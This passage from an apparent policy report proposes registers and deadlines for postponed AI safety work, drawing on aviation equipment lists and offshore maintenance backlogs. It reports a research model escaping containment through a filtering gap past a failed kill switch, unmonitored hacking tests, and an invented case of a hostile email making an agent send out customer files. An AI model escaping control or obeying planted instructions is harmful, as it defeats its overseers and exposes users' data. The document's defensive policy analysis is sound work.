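Developers sometimes stop work voluntarily to improve safety despite these incentives. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026, and that both acknowledged that slowing down put them at a competitive disadvantage.

OpenAI's two-week pause that summer applied to reinforcement learning on models it planned to release. The company writes that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it doesn't give a figure. It had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or reach the internet, and reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume.

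Safety researchers use the same clusters, so such a pause can interrupt their work too. OpenAI said in August that many Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure environments, and that it was moving safety and alignment work first.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that, in the escape that led to OpenAI's September pause, a research model got out through a gap in internet filtering and the kill switch failed. Both pauses therefore came after an incident, when the danger of carrying on was much easier to see. They are good evidence that OpenAI will give up research time after a serious warning, but weaker evidence about what it would do without one.

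Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model is a better counterexample because, by Amodei's account, no incident prompted it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic still held that its own guardrails prevented the misaligned behaviour that might make a pause necessary. The staff Anthropic moved to alignment and other projects came from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, Rojas reports. Those teams make its models more capable and keep them running.

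Anthropic didn't publish a dollar figure for the delay either. With the illustrative numbers above, postponing a $5 billion-a-year product by six weeks would push back about $575 million of sales. The actual cost could be much lower, because Anthropic kept its existing models on sale and had released Claude Fable 5.2 that month. It could also be higher if a competitor used the six weeks to overtake Anthropic. Nobody can estimate the cost properly until the next model is out.

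Amodei also announced an experimental 14-day wait after Anthropic trains any model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company won't use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Unlike the six-week delay, this wait will recur, so Anthropic will lose research time with every new frontier model.

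## How postponed work can be recorded and limited

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a simple rule about what the company may not do with a new model straight away. Older industries have more detailed rules for postponing work. They allow some delay because an airline that grounded an aircraft for every broken light would hardly ever fly. The rules settle in advance which repairs can wait, for how long, and what the owner has to do in the meantime.

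### Flying with a broken part

In the United States, an airliner normally may not take off with broken equipment unless the item is on the airline's minimum equipment list (MEL). The Federal Aviation Administration explains the system in *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023). The list exists because not every flight needs every piece of equipment. An aircraft whose de-icing system has failed can fly safely where there is no ice, and one without a landing light can fly by day. The list leaves out wings, engines and landing gear, which every flight needs.

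The system works in five steps:

1. The manufacturer proposes a list for each type of aircraft, and a board of FAA specialists develops it into a master list.
2. Each airline writes its own list from the master list. It can be stricter than the master list but never laxer, and an FAA inspector has to approve it and any later change.
3. When something breaks, staff look it up. If it isn't on the list, they have to repair it before take-off.
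4. If it is on the list, they record the fault and meet the conditions attached to it. A mechanic might have to lock a valve shut, or the crew might have to plan a lower route.
5. The airline repairs the fault before a deadline, or the aircraft stops flying.

The conditions have to be specific. The FAA won't approve a list that allows a fault "as required by" the regulations, because the crew would have to work out what the regulations require. An acceptable entry for a broken distance-measuring device limits the aircraft to altitudes below about 24,000 feet.

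Each item belongs to one of four repair categories:

| Category | Time allowed for the repair | Extension the airline can give itself |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item, in days, flights or hours | None |
| B | 3 days | One, of up to 3 days |
| C | 10 days | One, of up to 10 days |
| D | 120 days | None |

These are calendar days, not counting the day staff record the fault. If a mechanic records a category B fault at 10 a.m. on 26 January, the airline has until the end of 29 January to repair it. An airline that extends a deadline should tell the FAA within 24 hours, and it needs the FAA's permission for any further extension. The FAA can take the privilege away from an airline that abuses it.

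The airline also has to track its postponed repairs. Supervisors review how many each aircraft has, why each repair is late and when it should be finished. Staff have to consider how several faults might interact, and what would happen if something else failed during the flight.

That last requirement would be useful in AI development. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and left the tests unmonitored. Switching off the safeguards might have been acceptable if the tests had been monitored. A rule that applied to each gap separately could have allowed both.

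Category A is also worth copying, because its deadlines can be based on use instead of time. An aircraft that makes a few flights a day gets little use in ten days, but a popular chatbot might give millions of replies. A developer could limit the number of runs allowed before the repair, or require the repair before it trains its next model.

### Overdue work on oil platforms

Offshore oil companies have more discretion than airlines. In Britain, an operator lists its safety-critical elements, such as fire pumps and emergency valves, and plans how to check that they stay in good condition. HSE's *Safety critical elements good repair and condition*, written under earlier regulations, explains that an independent, competent person then reviews the list and the plan.

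An operator must assess the risk before postponing work on one of these elements. HSE inspects how operators do this, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*. It also plans its inspections using backlog figures that companies voluntarily report to their trade association, Offshore Energies UK (OEUK). Inspectors grade an operator's management of these elements, including its backlog, from 10 for "exemplary" to 60 for "unacceptable", according to another answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*. They completed 26 such inspections in 2019 and rated one operator "very poor".

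An HSE director quoted by the trade news site Energy Voice said the regulator expects an operator that postpones critical work either to put something equally effective in place or to get on with the work.

Energy Voice reported that HSE issued an improvement notice to the oil company Apache over 25,800 hours of overdue work on safety and environmentally critical equipment at seven installations. Apache had not done a risk assessment for more than 6,000 of those hours. The company said it was already planning the repairs when it received the notice.

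In a set of HSE documents, the largest backlog on any one British installation was 17,800 hours, on EnQuest's Magnus platform in December 2022. About 10,000 of those hours were postponed work on electrical equipment designed not to cause explosions, according to Energy Voice.

The British backlog has since shrunk. OEUK's *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025) reports that overdue hours continued to fall in 2024, and that the industry had no major oil or gas leak for the fifth year running. Minutes published by HSE (2025) mention a small rise in the last quarter of 2024, which OEUK put down to winter weather.

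Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, reports that overdue preventive maintenance on fixed installations nearly doubled in 2025, to its highest level since at least 2015. It rose on 40 of the 77 installations that reported hours, and two of them added more than 11,000 hours each. But the overdue work that mattered most for health, safety and the environment fell slightly. Havtil also reports 34 near misses that could have led to a major accident, about the same number as in other recent years.

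A single total would therefore have misrepresented the year. Such a total could also mislead in the opposite direction if a company cleared thousands of hours of painting but left one emergency valve untested.

Norwegian companies also report how often their safety equipment fails its tests. In 2025, 73 installations ran an average of 452 fire detector tests each, or about 33,000 in all. The average failure rate was 0.2 per cent, within the industry's limit of 1 per cent. The valves that cut off the pipelines feeding a platform exceeded the same limit, failing to close properly in 1.3 per cent of tests. A company can use figures like these to judge how long it can safely leave a valve untested.

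### A register for AI safety debt

Wallich and Douglas propose that AI developers keep a register of their safety debts, with a card for each gap. One of their examples is a chatbot that becomes an agent able to use tools. The card below illustrates how such a case might be recorded. It does not copy their form, and it adds a deadline and conditions like those airlines use.

| Entry | Invented example |
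|---|---|
| Safety claim | A hostile message can't do much harm, because the model only writes text for a person to read |
| Gap | The model will soon read email and run programs, and nobody has tested it against hostile emails |
| Principal | Four engineers for three weeks, to build the tests and fix what they find |
| Interest | Two more products will use the same email connection from June, and each would need its own fix |
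| Exposure | An email could make the model send out a customer's files within minutes, while staff review its logs once a day |
| Conditions and deadline | The model asks the customer before it sends a file or runs a program. The head of security has to close the gap within 21 days |

The developer can then close the gap before connecting the tools, connect them with restrictions until the deadline, accept the risk indefinitely, or leave the tools disconnected. Writing the card makes it harder to accept the risk without noticing, and it helps the developer choose a restriction. In this example, the harm would be over long before anybody read the logs, so a daily review wouldn't contain it. Asking the customer first might prevent it, though customers may get used to clicking "yes".

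A repair deadline makes little sense for the debts that Wallich and Douglas would mark "paydown unknown". The developer could instead set a deadline for reconsidering whether to keep using the model in the same way, and list the uses it will rule out until then. Airlines have no real equivalent, because a mechanic knows how to fix a landing light and the 120 days in category D don't depend on a scientific discovery.

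### What existing frameworks and laws would catch

AI developers already write several kinds of safety document, and some of them would reveal postponed work. The table compares them with a register.

| Document or law | Would it reveal a postponed task? | Would it set a deadline? | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety framework | Only if the framework names the task and somebody can check | Usually at a level of capability, not on a date | Yes, if the developer follows it |
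| Safety case | Yes, if the argument relies on the missing work and a reviewer notices | Not by itself | Only if somebody has to accept the case first |
| California's SB 53 | Partly, through published frameworks and reports | For reports, but not for most safety work | No |
| EU code of practice | Partly, through reports to the regulator | Mostly the release itself | Yes, through the developer's own commitment or the law behind the code |
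| Debt register | Yes, if somebody knows about the gap and records it | Yes | Not by itself |

Mengesha observes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' frameworks concentrate on capability tests, release conditions and limits on use. A framework can therefore work a bit like a minimum equipment list, requiring some safeguards before a model of a certain capability goes into use. But the developer writes both the list and the rules for changing it. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, a kind of change that an airline couldn't make to its list without the FAA's approval.

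A safety case is better than a register at exposing missing work, because it has to connect each claim to evidence. If a developer claims that a filter blocks weapons advice in every language, a reviewer can ask for the Korean results. But a safety case doesn't usually record when the developer will produce missing evidence, so it would work well alongside a register with an entry for each unsupported step in the argument.

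SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. If a developer promises a particular test in its framework and then skips it, the law lets California seek a fine but not block a release. The threat of a fine gives a developer's promises some legal force, but it may also encourage the developer to promise less.

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would introduce similar rules across the United States. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, it covers public frameworks, incident reports, and reports on models and the risks of using them internally. It also allows redactions. Some are reasonable, since a public list of unfixed weaknesses would help attackers, but a redaction could also hide a postponed task, so a regulator would need to see the unredacted version.

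The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to assess the most serious risks of each model, report to the EU's AI Office, and go ahead with the model only if they find the risks acceptable. The developer makes that judgement first, but the Act lets the European Commission require it to restrict or withdraw a model. This arrangement is the closest in the table to the FAA's power over an aircraft, but it has nothing like category B, which requires a named piece of work to be finished within three days.

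### Objections to keeping a register

Better tests may do more for safety than better records, because a register can only contain gaps that somebody knows about. A register would not have revealed how Claude Mythos 5 behaves when there are mixed signs that a network is real, because nobody had tested this. The 34 guidelines that Tukur and colleagues collected include many technical measures, such as continuous monitoring of a system's behaviour, training against attacks, and mathematical proofs for high-risk uses.

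It might have helped OpenAI to keep a register of the tests its monitors didn't cover. Someone would then have had to decide whether a hacking test could run without monitoring. A developer that can produce only a better test or a register should probably choose the test, but a register takes little work by comparison and can show which tests are missing.

Others would rely on liability and insurance. If developers had to pay for the harm they cause, they could decide for themselves which work was worth doing on time. This would address a problem described in a Lawfare article, that frontier AI companies "continue to underinvest in safety". But a court has to know what the developer did and didn't do. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that poor transparency about safety measures and testing makes it hard to establish liability after harm occurs. They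 propose fuller safety documentation, drawing on practice in nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. An insurer would want much the same documents before setting a price.

Liability could also make a register less honest. A dated card that describes a known danger and carries a manager's name would be strong evidence for anyone suing the developer, so lawyers might advise staff to write as little as possible. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by making a missing record count more heavily against a company than an honest entry does.

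A third difficulty is that developers would report their own backlogs of safety work. Offshore companies do this too, and their figures are imperfect even with a regulator overseeing them. Havtil found that companies reported a smaller backlog for surfaces, fire protection and insulation than its audits of some operators indicated. Reported unfinished repair work also rose in 2025, mainly because one operator had started to include more kinds of failure. Similarly, a developer that began recording its gaps thoroughly would look worse than a careless one.

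The offshore figures are still useful because inspectors can compare them with the equipment. In Britain, HSE could establish that Apache had thousands of hours of work with no risk assessment. For AI, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues) proposes that developers report safety-critical information to government and others. A regulator could then compare developers and ask about anything missing, but it would need access to test records to check whether the entries were true.

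The most serious objection is that a register of postponed work could make neglected work look as if it were being managed. Pittsburgh had a similar record for the Fern Hollow Bridge, but the repairs inspectors recommended never appeared in the state's tracking reports, and the city never made them.

HSE (2025) found a similar problem at oil companies, where overdue inspections of hulls, tanks and moorings on floating production vessels were not visible within the overall backlog of safety-critical work. In Norway, more than 40 per cent of oil and gas workers think inadequate maintenance has made their workplace less safe, although their employers send figures to the regulator.

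A register alone doesn't prevent this. An airline's list works because missing a deadline automatically grounds the aircraft. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a restriction that takes effect when a deadline passes, such as disconnecting the model from email, unless somebody outside the product team agrees to an extension. Without a consequence of this kind, the objection is largely right.

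### What aviation has and AI lacks

Aviation's system depends on three things that AI developers don't yet have. The first is an agreed list of essential equipment. Specialists can say which parts a particular aircraft needs to fly at night or in icing conditions, but nobody has settled which safeguards a model needs before it can work alone for a day. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard, which consists of defences some developers already use, could begin a master list. The British offshore approach may be easier to adopt soon. Each developer would list its own critical safeguards, and an independent reviewer would check the list for omissions.

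Airlines and oil companies can collect data on failures over decades and use it to set deadlines for repairs. AI developers could start collecting it for the parts that outlast a single model, such as monitors, filters and isolated test environments. If several developers published how often these parts failed routine tests, as Norwegian companies do for fire detectors, a deadline of three or ten days would be less of a guess.

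AI also has no equivalent of the inspector who can routinely ground an aircraft. The US government told Anthropic to restrict two models in 2026, and the European Commission can intervene under the AI Act, but these are exceptional measures. An FAA inspector approves an airline's list of permitted faults before the airline uses it, and an aircraft with any other fault may not take off, even if nobody at the FAA knows about the fault. A frontier developer can generally start using a new model inside the company without asking anyone, and can keep using it after missing its own deadline for a repair.
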